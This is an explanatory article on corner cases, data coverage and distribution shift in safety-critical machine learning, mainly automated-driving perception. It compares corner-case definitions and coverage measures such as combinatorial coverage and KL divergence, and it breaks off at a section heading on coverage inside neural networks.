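# Corner cases, data coverage and distribution shift in safety-critical machine learning

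## How a learned component depends on its data

A safety-critical system, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a hospital ventilator or a car's brakes, is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Engineers have traditionally built such systems from parts with written specifications, and their safety record is impressive. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), at the 2022 accident rate for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

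Engineers train a learned component to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post by supplying many examples, instead of writing the rules themselves. An algorithm adjusts the component until its answers fit the examples. The component is therefore only as trustworthy as the match between those examples and the situations in which it is later used. The match can fail because a situation is too rare to appear in the data (roughly, a "corner case"), or because roads, patients or sensors change after training. Most of the research concerns driving, but medicine, aviation and chemical sensing have the same problem.

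### Training and testing

A perception model is a learned model that turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which every training example pairs an input with the right answer, called a label. For a camera image, a person draws a box around each object and names the object. The model is typically a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes a batch of images, and a loss function converts its mistakes into a single number, with penalties for missed objects, wrong names and badly placed boxes. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower that number, and repeats the process many times.

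What the algorithm minimises is an average. In the notation of Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a textbook chapter, the training error of a model $f$ on $n$ examples is

$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(x_i, y_i, f(x_i)),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $l$ the loss on that one example. Every example carries the same weight, whether it shows an empty motorway or a child behind a parked van.

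A low training error is little evidence that a model will work on new data, because a large network can memorise its examples, even ones with random labels. Developers therefore set aside some of the labelled data as a test set before training, and measure the finished model on it. They often keep a third part, the validation set, for choosing between versions of the model, so that the test set stays unused until the final measurement. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

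Estimating a model's error in use from its test error requires the training data, the test data and the data the model will meet in use to come from the same probability distribution, so that each kind of input, with its right answer, appears with the same probability in all three. The examples must also be independent of one another. Under these conditions, the test error is an unbiased estimate of the error in use, with a known margin of error. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that about 10,000 test examples suffice for 95% confidence that the measured error rate lies within one percentage point of the true one. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. It also holds only for a model chosen without reference to the test set. If developers try twenty versions on the same test set and keep the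 best, that version may have scored highest by chance.

The guarantee depends on the assumption of identical distributions. A model's error under one distribution cannot be inferred from its error under another without further information or assumptions about how the two are related.

### Rare failures inside a good average

Suppose that one image in a thousand shows a person in a wheelchair, and that the model misses every one of them. These failures lower its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and a drop from 99.0% to 98.9% would not alarm a developer. In a test set of 10,000 images, only ten would show the problem. The developer could not be sure that the drop was real, because at an error rate near 1%, the 95% margin on a set of that size is about 0.2 points either way.

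Training, like the score, favours common cases. Suppose a training set has a million images, a thousand of them from a rare class. A change to the parameters lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of the 999,000 ordinary images and raises it by 5 on each of the thousand rare ones. The total loss falls by 9,990 on the ordinary images and rises by 5,000 on the rare ones. The average improves, so the algorithm accepts the change. Training a network with spare capacity may produce parameters that work for both groups, but nothing in the objective favours the rare one. The National Academies committee says that statistical learning gives up performance on rare cases to gain it on common ones, and that error rates rise if the rare cases later become common. A typical example is a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used in a hospital for military veterans.

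Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019) write in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in a safety-critical system. For many other products, the average is a reasonable measure. A film recommender, for example, is still good if it fails one viewer in a thousand.

### Integrity and the operational design domain

The average does not measure what safety engineers call integrity, the degree to which people can rely on a system to do its safety-relevant job. The official definition, in Electropedia's *safety integrity* (2017), an entry in the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, requires the system to achieve its safety functions under "all the stated conditions", in a stated environment and for a stated duration. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508, as worded in Johnson's *IEC 61508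 (Definitions)*, defines integrity as a probability of satisfactory performance and grades it in four levels. Traffic lights might need level 1, and the electronic flight controls of an airliner level 4.

The requirement applies to all stated conditions, so if these include rainy nights, excellent performance on sunny afternoons cannot compensate for poor performance on rainy nights, however few there are. It also applies for the whole stated duration, and a camera that met it when new may not meet it after five winters.

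For automated vehicles, the stated conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD). *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, follows the engineering association SAE in defining it as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, geography, time of day and the presence or absence of particular kinds of traffic or road. A robotaxi that works all night in a rainy city has a wider ODD than a system that drives only on motorways in dry daylight.

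Declaring an operational design domain (ODD) limits what developers have to prove, but they must also plan for when the vehicle leaves it. Under guidance from the University of York, developers should show that the vehicle drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, by handing over to a driver or by other means. Detection is difficult because, although a car can get its position from satellites, it may have to judge fog or heavy rain using a camera and another learned model, which also makes mistakes.

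### The problem as researchers posed it in 2016 and 2018

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists five ways in which learning systems might cause accidents. One is distributional shift, a difference between the data in training and the data in use. The paper's goal is for a model trained on a distribution $p_0$ and used on a distribution $p^*$ to often perform well on $p^*$ and to detect when it is performing badly.

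Developers have plenty of labelled data during training but little or none in service, so no one marks the model's wrong answers there. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes first-hand experience with speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and failed on noisy ones, often with high confidence. A safety check that uses a learned model, such as a visual test of whether the route ahead is clear, can also fail without warning. The paper is a research agenda and did not measure how often such failures occur. Its main illustration is a fictional cleaning robot that applies habits learned on a factory floor to an office.

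Two years later, three engineers at DENSO, a Japanese maker of car components, described the matter as one of quality assurance. In *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018) asked what exactly a manufacturer's guarantee of a part covers. For a perception model, they answered with a table that gives each test condition a share of the test data and its own required error rates. The 2018 paper filled in the requirements for fine days and rainy nights, and the 2019 version added the other two conditions.

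| Condition | Share of test data | Pedestrians the model must classify correctly | Vehicles the model must classify correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Fine night | 30% | 85% | 85% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 85% | 85% |

The percentages are only illustrative, and no one would release a car that mistook one pedestrian in ten for a vehicle. The example shows how priorities depend on conditions. On a fine day there are many pedestrians, so the engineers prioritized classifying them correctly. On a rainy night most road users are in vehicles, so the priority shifts to classifying vehicles correctly.

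With equal numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, every row of the table corresponds to 85% accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time in the first three conditions but only 50% of the time on rainy nights, no better than chance, has an overall accuracy of 90.5%. It would meet a single overall target of 85% despite failing the table's target for rainy nights.

The DENSO engineers also discuss where test data come from. Developers usually pool everything collected during development and divide it at random. This makes the training and test sets alike, as the theory requires, but leaves their relation to the data in operation unknown. Suppose the test drivers mostly stayed in on wet evenings, so that only 1% of a million images show rainy nights. A random 80/20 split puts about 8,000 of those images in the training set and 2,000 in the test set, 1% of each. The model that is right only half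 the time on rainy nights scores 94.6% on this test set, but its accuracy will be 90.5% for customers who meet rainy nights 10% of the time. Collecting ten times as many images in the same way would narrow the margin of error around 94.6% without bringing the estimate closer to 90.5%.

Kuwajima and colleagues proposed first deciding what the operating environment will look like, then writing that down as a distribution and collecting test data to fit it. Their 2019 paper treats the test set as the requirements specification and the training set as the design specification. This improves on a random split, but much of the difficulty remains because someone still has to forecast the share of each condition. The four conditions add up to 100%, which leaves no room for snow or for low sun at dusk. Each condition also averages over many situations, so a model could satisfy the rainy-night requirement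 and still miss every cyclist in a dark cape.

The engineers complained in 2018 that methods for describing the assumed environment were not organised. That has partly changed. The standard ISO 34503 now sets out a hierarchical taxonomy for describing an ODD, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the draft from that March required manufacturers to describe the roads, weather, lighting and traffic their systems were designed for. However, describing the domain does not show that the data represent it.

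### Why ordinary safety engineering does not transfer directly

In established practice, engineers derive requirements from hazards, design to those requirements, and check that the product meets each one. The National Academies committee, which surveyed the field as of the end of 2024, found that a learned component disrupts this sequence near the start. Its training examples take the place of the written functional specification that a conventional component has, and they always leave gaps because no one can collect every possible combination of camera image and laser scan. Safety then depends on the model behaving sensibly in those gaps, and engineers have no general way to guarantee that it will.

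Later checks are also weaker for a learned component than for conventional software. Engineers can prove properties of conventional software, but no one knows how to state formally, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. Existing proofs for neural networks cover only narrow classes of small disturbances and do not scale to the largest models. An inspector also cannot tell from reading millions of parameters that wheelchairs were missing from the training data. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing, which depends on data in the ways described above.

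The National Academies committee illustrates the size of the shortfall by comparing the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with a common requirement in safety-critical systems of one error in a billion. The comparison is loose because an ImageNet score counts single photographs, while a car sees the same pedestrian in many successive frames and often with several sensors, so one misread frame need not cause a system failure. But frames of the same scene tend to share whatever made the first one hard, so repetition helps less than it would if the errors were independent. The committee concludes that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The surrounding system has to compensate for the errors, for instance by using radar that still works when the camera fails, or by slowing down when the model's estimated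 uncertainty is high.

For the learned component, the National Academies committee recommends an approach close to the DENSO table. Developers would divide the operating domain into scenarios, set a required accuracy for each based on the harm an error would cause, and collect training and test data for each scenario. The committee wants a separate team to gather the test data so that one team's oversights do not affect both datasets. The list of scenarios may be nearly complete for a warehouse, but a public road is what the committee calls an open world, where new kinds of vehicles and obstacles appear even within the stated domain. If neither team thinks of a scenario, it will be missing from both the table and the data.

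## What counts as a corner case

Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of a corner case. "A rare situation" is too vague for a developer who has to decide which of a million recordings to keep and label. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) called corner case detection an "ill-defined problem" because no accepted definition existed.

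In an older usage, test engineers distinguish corner cases from edge cases. *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (Connected Automated Driving, 2021) quotes the specification DIN SAE SPEC 91381, which defines an edge case by the extreme value, or mere presence, of one or more parameters. A corner case combines two or more values that the system can handle separately but that rarely occur together. However, participants at a workshop held by ARCADE (2021), a European project on automated driving, concluded that a United Nations working group was using different definitions.

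Definitions written for machine learning mostly drop the distinction. They disagree about whether a corner case is unusual because of the road scene, the training data or the model. Four situations illustrate the disagreement: a traffic jam, a child emerging from behind a parked car, a light haze, and a known object in an odd place, such as a tree lying across the road.

### An unpredictable object in the car's path

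Bolte's team, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, defined a corner case as "a non-predictable relevant object/class in relevant location". All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that suddenly enters the camera image may be unpredictable, but it does not count because it has no bearing on driving. A pedestrian behaving erratically does not count if he is far from the car's path. A dangerous event that the system can predict does not count either, because the system is expected to respond to it.

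The team turned this into a score for each video frame. One network predicts the next frame from the previous ones, and another assigns every pixel to one of 19 classes. The raw score for frame $t$ is

$$\epsilon'_t = \sum_{i} e_{t,\text{rel}}^2(i)\left(1 - \frac{h_i}{H-1}\right),$$

where $e_{t,\text{rel}}(i)$ is the difference between the predicted and the actual image at pixel $i$. The detector sets this difference to zero unless the pixel belongs to one of eight classes that can move, such as people, cars and bicycles. The row number $h_i$ counts up from the bottom of an image with $H$ rows, so errors near the bottom, where close objects usually appear, weigh most. In a demonstration video, the highest score fell on a woman suddenly crossing the road at a bend. The team had no labelled corner cases with which to measure accuracy.

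Because of how it handles relevance, the detector misses two kinds of corner case. A fallen tree belongs to the class "vegetation", so it scores zero even if it blocks the lane. And if the labelling network mistakes a pedestrian for part of the road, the detector discards the prediction error at those pixels, even though perception has failed there. The detector also rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. If it does so within the video under analysis, the most surprising frame scores 1 even if the drive was uneventful.

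### Five levels, with examples

Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving*, adopted Bolte's wording but sorted corner cases into five levels, from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image | Dead pixels; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The general surroundings | Heavy snow; driving on the left after crossing to Britain |
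| Object | A single thing | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | The place or number of known things | A fallen tree in the road; a rush-hour traffic jam |
| Scenario | A sequence of events | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

The examples go well beyond the definition. Snow is not an object, and the scenario level includes "novel" scenarios, such as joining a motorway for the first time, that carry no added danger. The examples are useful in practice because Breitenstein and colleagues describe them concretely enough for a team to go out and film them before anyone has trained a model.

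Heidecker, Breitenstein and colleagues (2021), in *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving*, extended the scheme to radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They grouped the levels into layers. The sensor layer holds broken hardware and physical effects such as glare, the content layer holds the domain, object and scene levels, and the temporal layer holds scenarios. They also added a method layer for failures that come from the model, for instance because its training data were incomplete. Finding a method-layer case requires running the model, whereas a person can recognise a fallen tree in a photograph.

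No such list can be complete. Breitenstein's team accepted that there are infinitely many corner cases. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that deriving them from the operational design domain is difficult because many are, by definition, missing from its description. The levels are broad enough to classify almost any surprise afterwards, but a category for "unknown objects" would not have led anyone to film electric scooters before they appeared on the streets.

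### Expected loss, weighted by relevance

Another definition replaces the list with a calculation. It starts from the loss and counts an input $x$ as a corner case if

$$\min_{\hat y}\int w(x,y,c)\; l(y,\hat y)\; p(y\mid x)\,dy > \tau.$$

$p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right answer for the input $x$, and $l(y,\hat y)$ is the penalty for answering $\hat y$ when $y$ is right. The weight $w$ is how much the case matters in the task context $c$, and the developer chooses the threshold $\tau$. The left-hand side is the lowest weighted expected penalty that any answer could achieve.

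Suppose a blurred shape has a 10% chance of being a pedestrian, any wrong answer has a loss of 1 before weighting, and the threshold is an expected loss of 0.5. If the shape is directly ahead, the developer might give a missed pedestrian a weight of 20 and a false alarm a weight of 1. The expected loss is then 20 × 0.1 = 2 for answering "clear road" and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for answering "pedestrian". The lower figure exceeds the threshold, so the image is a corner case. If the same shape is far away and a missed pedestrian has a weight of only 2, the expected loss for "clear road" is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the image is ordinary.

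The example also shows that the result depends heavily on the weights, and the formula doesn't determine whether a missed pedestrian should count 20 times as much as a false alarm or 200 times. *What Does Really Count* (Breitenstein, 2023) tried to make the choice less arbitrary by computing a relevance weight for each pixel from visual criteria and physical attributes, although someone still has to choose the criteria.

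The formula's result also depends on which probability $p(y\mid x)$ stands for. If it is the true probability, the formula measures only how ambiguous the image is. A bear standing in full daylight has one right label, so it would never count as a corner case, however badly a model handled it. In practice developers use the model's own estimate, so the bear counts if the model is unsure about it. But the formula then misses images on which the model is confident and wrong. If the model gives the pedestrian directly ahead a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, the weighted loss is 0.02 and the image does not count as a corner case.

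*Corner case data description and detection* (2021) ties the definition even more explicitly to one model. It defines an input as a corner case if some change to it, no larger than a small bound $\varepsilon$, makes the model's answer differ from the correct label. This includes inputs the model already gets wrong and inputs close to the boundary between two answers. Retraining moves that boundary, so a manufacturer that updates its model every month would have to identify its corner cases again after each update.

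### Improbable under the training data

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, wanted a definition free of both hand-written lists and a particular model. They start from the training set $D_O$ of sensor readings and labels. A new reading $\tilde x$ with label $\tilde y$ is a corner case if and only if

$$P_{D_O}(\tilde x,\tilde y)\approx 0,$$

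that is, if such a pair has almost no probability under the distribution of the training data. They distinguish two types. In a covariate corner case, the whole input looks unfamiliar but its content is known:

$$P_{D_O,X}(\tilde x)\approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad P_{D_O,Y}(\tilde y)>0.$$

In a semantic corner case, an unfamiliar thing appears in an otherwise familiar image. The label has almost no probability, nor does the part of the image that shows the object, $\tilde x_{\bar d}$, but the image as a whole, $\tilde x_{d}$, does:

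$$P_{D_O,Y}(\tilde y)\approx 0,\quad P_{D_O,X}(\tilde x_{\bar d})\approx 0,\quad P_{D_O,X}(\tilde x_{d})>0.$$

Cityscapes, a widely used set of street images from 50 cities, contains no bad weather or aeroplanes. For a model trained on it, fog would be a covariate corner case and an aeroplane would be a semantic one. Fog would no longer be a corner case once it was added to the training set, so data collectors can use the definition to decide when to stop collecting.

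The main objection is that almost every exact image has negligible probability. The number of possible greyscale images of just 256 by 512 pixels has more than 315,000 digits. A new photograph of an empty, sunny street will match none of the million images in a training set, so on a literal reading it is a corner case too. The semantic formula has a related problem, because an exact image cannot be more probable than one of its parts. Both conditions make sense only if "the image" means something coarser, such as the general look of the scene.

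The usual remedy is to estimate a density, which measures how thickly the training data cluster around a point, but density can be a poor guide to what is normal. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. Yet anyone who saw 1,000 heads would suspect a fault. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes the same effect in a high-dimensional normal distribution, where nearly all samples fall far from the densest point. Some researchers attribute the failures of density-based detectors to badly estimated densities instead.

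Better estimates would not remove the difficulty, because density depends on the measurement scale. Suppose brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dark image at 0.1 and a bright one at 0.9 then lie in equally dense regions. If an engineer records the logarithm of brightness instead, the bright image lies in a region nine times as dense as the dark one, though the images and their information have not changed. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) makes the general point that a reversible change of representation can alter which of two inputs looks more regular, even when the density is known perfectly.

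*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) partly defends density as a criterion, proving that it is the best possible one if unfamiliar inputs are spread uniformly. But inputs spread uniformly over brightness are not uniform over its logarithm, so someone still has to choose the representation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) recommends choosing one that keeps the attributes that matter for the distinction and ideally nothing else. That is sound advice, but following it requires the human judgement that Schmidt and colleagues hoped to avoid. Their detector can also estimate density in a network's internal features, in which case what counts as unfamiliar depends on the model too.

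### A defect that the situation exposes

*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) distinguishes corner cases from edge cases. An icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian together make a corner case, because each is normal and only the combination is rare. The combination is also an edge case only if it causes trouble that ordinary design work would not have dealt with. An edge case can look unremarkable to a person, such as a light haze in which the car's perception fails. It is an edge case because it unexpectedly activates a defect in the requirements, design or implementation.

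Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* later defines an edge case for learned systems as anything under-represented in the training data, whether or not people think it is rare. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no scenes in rain or near construction sites. The data may also lack a particular combination of things. For example, a car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round.

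This view fits what safety engineers care about, but it is hard to apply in advance. Koopman holds that, equipment faults aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle means by definition that it has met an edge case. No failure could then be evidence against the claim that thin training data was the cause, even though wrong labels or a badly chosen loss function can also cause mistakes. The definition also depends on the system, so a situation that one company's car mishandles may be routine for another's.

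### The four situations compared

The table applies each definition as its proponents stated it or, for Bolte's, as the team built it. Koopman's column uses his 2019 criterion.

| Situation | Unpredictable object | Levels | Weighted loss | Low probability | Exposed defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic jam | No, if the cars move predictably | Yes, scene level | Only if the model is unsure about nearby vehicles | Only if the training data lack jams | Only if the system handles it badly |
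| Child from behind a parked car | Yes | Yes, scenario level | Depends on the task | Not from a single ordinary image | Only if the design has not dealt with it |
| Light haze | No | Doubtful: a slight domain shift | Only if the model becomes unsure | Covariate, if the representation registers haze | Yes, if perception fails |
| Fallen tree in the road | No, trees are not a relevant class | Yes, scene level | Depends on the weight and the model | Depends on whether the model uses location | Only if the system handles it badly |

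Traffic jams are the clearest example of the problem with fixed lists of corner cases. Schmidt and colleagues objected that BMW and Daimler had systems on the market that drove the car themselves only in traffic jams. The training data for these systems presumably contained little else, so a developer who followed the list would pay for more traffic-jam data.

The example of the child shows a weakness in Schmidt's own definition. One frame shows parked cars, and the next shows a child in front of them. Both may be common in the training data, so neither image is improbable, and the danger comes from what the first one does not show. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge this and call such situations observability corner cases, which a system must handle through context or learned caution, such as slowing down near parked cars. They leave sequences to later work. Under the weighted loss, the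 result depends on the task. A model that only names visible objects may have no difficulty with either frame, while one that forecasts movement should be uncertain before the child appears. The label can vary even within the levels. A person stepping out from behind a trailer is an "anomalous" scenario if the training data contained nothing similar, but Bogdoll and colleagues classed a pedestrian temporarily hidden at an intersection as "risky", the label for dangers already seen in training.

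A person looking through hazy recordings would probably see nothing worth keeping, and a detector of surprising movement would probably flag nothing. To find the model's errors, someone has to compare its answers with correct labels, including on images where the model is confident.

Schmidt and colleagues say that a known object in an unusual place, such as the fallen tree, behaves like an unknown object if the model depends on location, and is not a corner case otherwise. Two companies with identical training sets could therefore disagree about whether the same tree is a corner case, although the definition was meant to depend only on the data.

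The definition of a corner case determines what ends up in the training set. A team that saves only clips with unpredicted movement will collect children and cyclists but no haze. A team that searches for improbable images will find fog and aeroplanes but may discard images of children. It may also stop searching too early, because if wheelchair users appear in one image in a thousand, their share is arguably not "near zero", yet the model could still miss every one. That failure would count as a corner case under Koopman's criterion, but only after a test or an accident had revealed it.

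The definitions also become usable at different times. Before a project has any data, a team can work only from a list such as Breitenstein's. Definitions based on density require a training set, those based on uncertainty require a trained model, and those based on defects require people to test or deploy the system. Developers should not automatically remove a case from the test set when it stops meeting one definition. Once they add foggy images to the training data, fog is no longer a corner case in Schmidt's sense, but the car may still fail in it.

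## What it means for data to cover an operating domain

Coverage is how much of the operating domain a dataset represents. Covering a situation in the training data gives the model a chance to learn it, and covering it in the test data lets the developer check whether the model did. If fog appears only in the training set, the model may handle it well, but the test doesn't measure this. If fog appears only in the test set, a poor score reveals the gap. If fog appears in neither, the score stays high despite the gap. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets tends to leave the same situations out of both.

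The number of examples matters as well. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that many faults in conventional software are deterministic, so a tester can find them by trying the triggering combination of inputs once. A model learns from repetition, so one foggy image among a million training images may have no effect on it. One foggy image is also too few for testing, because a model that fails on half of all foggy images has an even chance of passing.

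A model may also receive inputs from outside its operating domain. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) distinguish inputs that arise in normal operation from those caused by an attacker or a failure elsewhere in the system. A fly on the camera lens is part of normal operation and a cracked lens is a failure, so a dataset may cover one and omit the other. They list measuring how completely a dataset covers the operating domain as an open challenge. Researchers have since proposed many measures, which differ mainly in how they describe the domain.

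### Counting combinations of conditions

The simplest description is a list of attributes, such as weather, light and road type, each with a few possible values. A dataset would cover the domain completely if it contained every combination. With twelve attributes of five values each, there are

$$5^{12} = 244{,}140{,}625$$

combinations. A team that recorded a new one every second would need nearly eight years to see each of them once.

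Software testers avoid this explosion by covering combinations of only a few values at a time, such as pairs. Twelve attributes with five values each form 66 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 1,650. A single scene contains 66 pairs of values, one for each pair of attributes, so covering all 1,650 takes at least 25 scenes. The actual minimum is somewhat higher, because 25 scenes can cover every pair of values for at most six five-valued attributes.

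Suppose a team reaches 100% pairwise coverage with 50 scenes. Those scenes include only about 0.00002% of the full combinations. They also miss most groups of three values, because there are 220 × 125 = 27,500 such groups and 50 scenes can contain at most 50 × 220 = 11,000, or 40%. For example, the team might have scenes of a white lorry driving ahead under a bright sky, a red lorry crossing the road under a bright sky, and a white lorry crossing at dusk. These contain every pair from "white", "crossing" and "bright sky", but the team may still have no scene of a white lorry crossing under a bright sky. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) uses a camera's failure to recognise a white truck to illustrate that accidents involve several conditions at once.

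The general measure is $t$-way combinatorial coverage, where $t$ is the size of the group. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|},$$

where $D^t$ is the set of $t$-way combinations in the dataset $D$ and $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid ones. A training set with 1,500 of the 1,650 pairs has a pairwise coverage of 90.9%. To compare a test set $D_T$ with a training set $D_S$, they use the share of the test set's combinations that the training set lacks:

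$$SDCC^t(D_T, D_S) = \frac{|D_T^t \setminus D_S^t|}{|D_T^t|}.$$

If 60 of the 1,200 pairs in the test set never occur in training, the result is 5%. A developer who wants a demanding test should look for a high figure. A figure near zero may mean that the training data are thorough, but a random split of a narrow dataset would give the same result.

In an experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Cody and colleagues used combinatorial coverage to choose test sets that were difficult for a model and training sets that made it more robust. A pair counts as covered under this measure whether it occurs once or 100,000 times, so Lanus and colleagues measured how often each combination occurs in the training data. In a pilot study on one open dataset with several older learning algorithms, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, so evening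 them out would not reliably improve performance. Adding data did not always remove the effect.

The score also depends on which attributes are listed. If clothing colour is left out, pairwise coverage can reach 100% even if the data include nobody in bright yellow, the gap that Koopman's team found in an early perception system. A list can also produce scenes that rarely occur. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) use a similar measure that can help generate new scenes to raise the score, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow. They advise filtering these scenes by how likely each one is and how hard it would be to record.

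### Scenarios and their probabilities

Many dangers develop over time, like the child stepping out from behind a parked car, but a list of conditions describes only a single moment. Scenario coverage therefore counts sequences of events. *What Did I Learn?* (de Gelder et al., 2025) distinguishes how much of the operating domain a set of recorded scenarios covers from how much of the driving data a catalogue of scenario types covers. If a catalogue has 40 types and a team has recorded 36 of them, the team knows to record the other four next. If 30 of the team's 1,000 hours of driving fit none of the 40 types, the catalogue itself is incomplete.

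Counts of this kind measure completeness, meaning whether each situation is present at all. Estimating how often a system will fail also requires representativeness, meaning that situations are as common in the test data as they are in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the difference with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Both test sets cover both animals, but neither matches the proportions in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs. The classifier's accuracy there is 90.7%.

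Wiesbrock's method extends the DENSO engineers' table of four weather conditions to a much larger domain. The engineer first writes an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur and their properties. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, such as "black dog" or "red signal, far away, left of the track". Each class needs a probability, and for twelve attributes with five values each, a complete table would have over 244 million entries. The engineer instead supplies the share of each individual value, only 60 numbers in all, and writes functions that describe how the attributes depend on each other, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm combines the shares and functions into a full probability model. Testers draw classes at random from the model, turn each into a concrete test, and estimate the failure rate from the results. Wiesbrock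 demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains.

The dependencies between conditions matter a great deal. If fog is present 5% of the time and darkness 30%, foggy nights could make up anything from 0% to 5% of driving. Treating the two as independent gives 1.5%, but fog may be more common at night. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even rough statistical models worked much better than combinatorial selection.

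Ideally, the engineer keeps subdividing the classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any example within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly achievable in practice. Drawing tests in realistic proportions also yields few examples of rare classes. Developers can deliberately collect more of them and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Either tester in the example could have obtained 90.7% by multiplying the cat result by 4/7 and the dog result by 3/7, then adding the two.

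Checking whether existing data match the intended proportions requires a measure of the difference between two distributions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $P$ is the target distribution and $Q$ the distribution of the data. It is zero when the two agree. The table applies it to the shares of the DENSO example and an invented dataset in which only 1% of images show rainy nights.

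| Condition | Target share | Share of the data | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | 40% | 60% | −0.162 |
| Fine night | 30% | 29% | 0.010 |
| Rainy day | 20% | 10% | 0.139 |
| Rainy night | 10% | 1% | 0.230 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.217 |

All four conditions are present, so the dataset is complete by a simple count. Stefani and colleagues would rate its divergence "moderate" and recommend collecting more data for the underrepresented conditions. They treat a divergence of 0.5 or more as a failure.

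Their own data came from simulated encounters between aircraft, with 1.97 million rows for each of two collision-avoidance systems. They divided each variable's range into bins and compared the counts with a target. For the altitude difference between the aircraft, the data filled 89.65% of the bins, but its divergence from the target was 1.04 because most encounters lay within 500 feet of equal altitude, while the target spread them across 2,800 feet in each direction. The same altitude data scored "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V. The team had chosen the target using expert judgement, and the original simulations were not designed to match it, so the mismatch reflects the assumption as much as the data. The method also examines one variable at a time, so a dataset could match the targets for fog and darkness but contain no foggy nights.

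Engineers can also start from the data and derive the domain from them. A common approach draws a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data points. If a team has tested only at 30 km/h in town and 120 km/h on motorways, the hull includes 75 km/h, where it has no data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead place a smooth bump around each recorded point $x_i$ and combine the bumps into

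$$\alpha(x) = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

If a condition is close to two recorded points, with values of 0.6 and 0.5, its combined value is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, and it belongs to the domain if this exceeds a chosen threshold. A domain defined this way follows irregular shapes better than a hull does. However, a domain derived from the training data cannot be used to judge whether those data are sufficient, because it omits any conditions the test drivers missed.

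### Coverage inside a neural network

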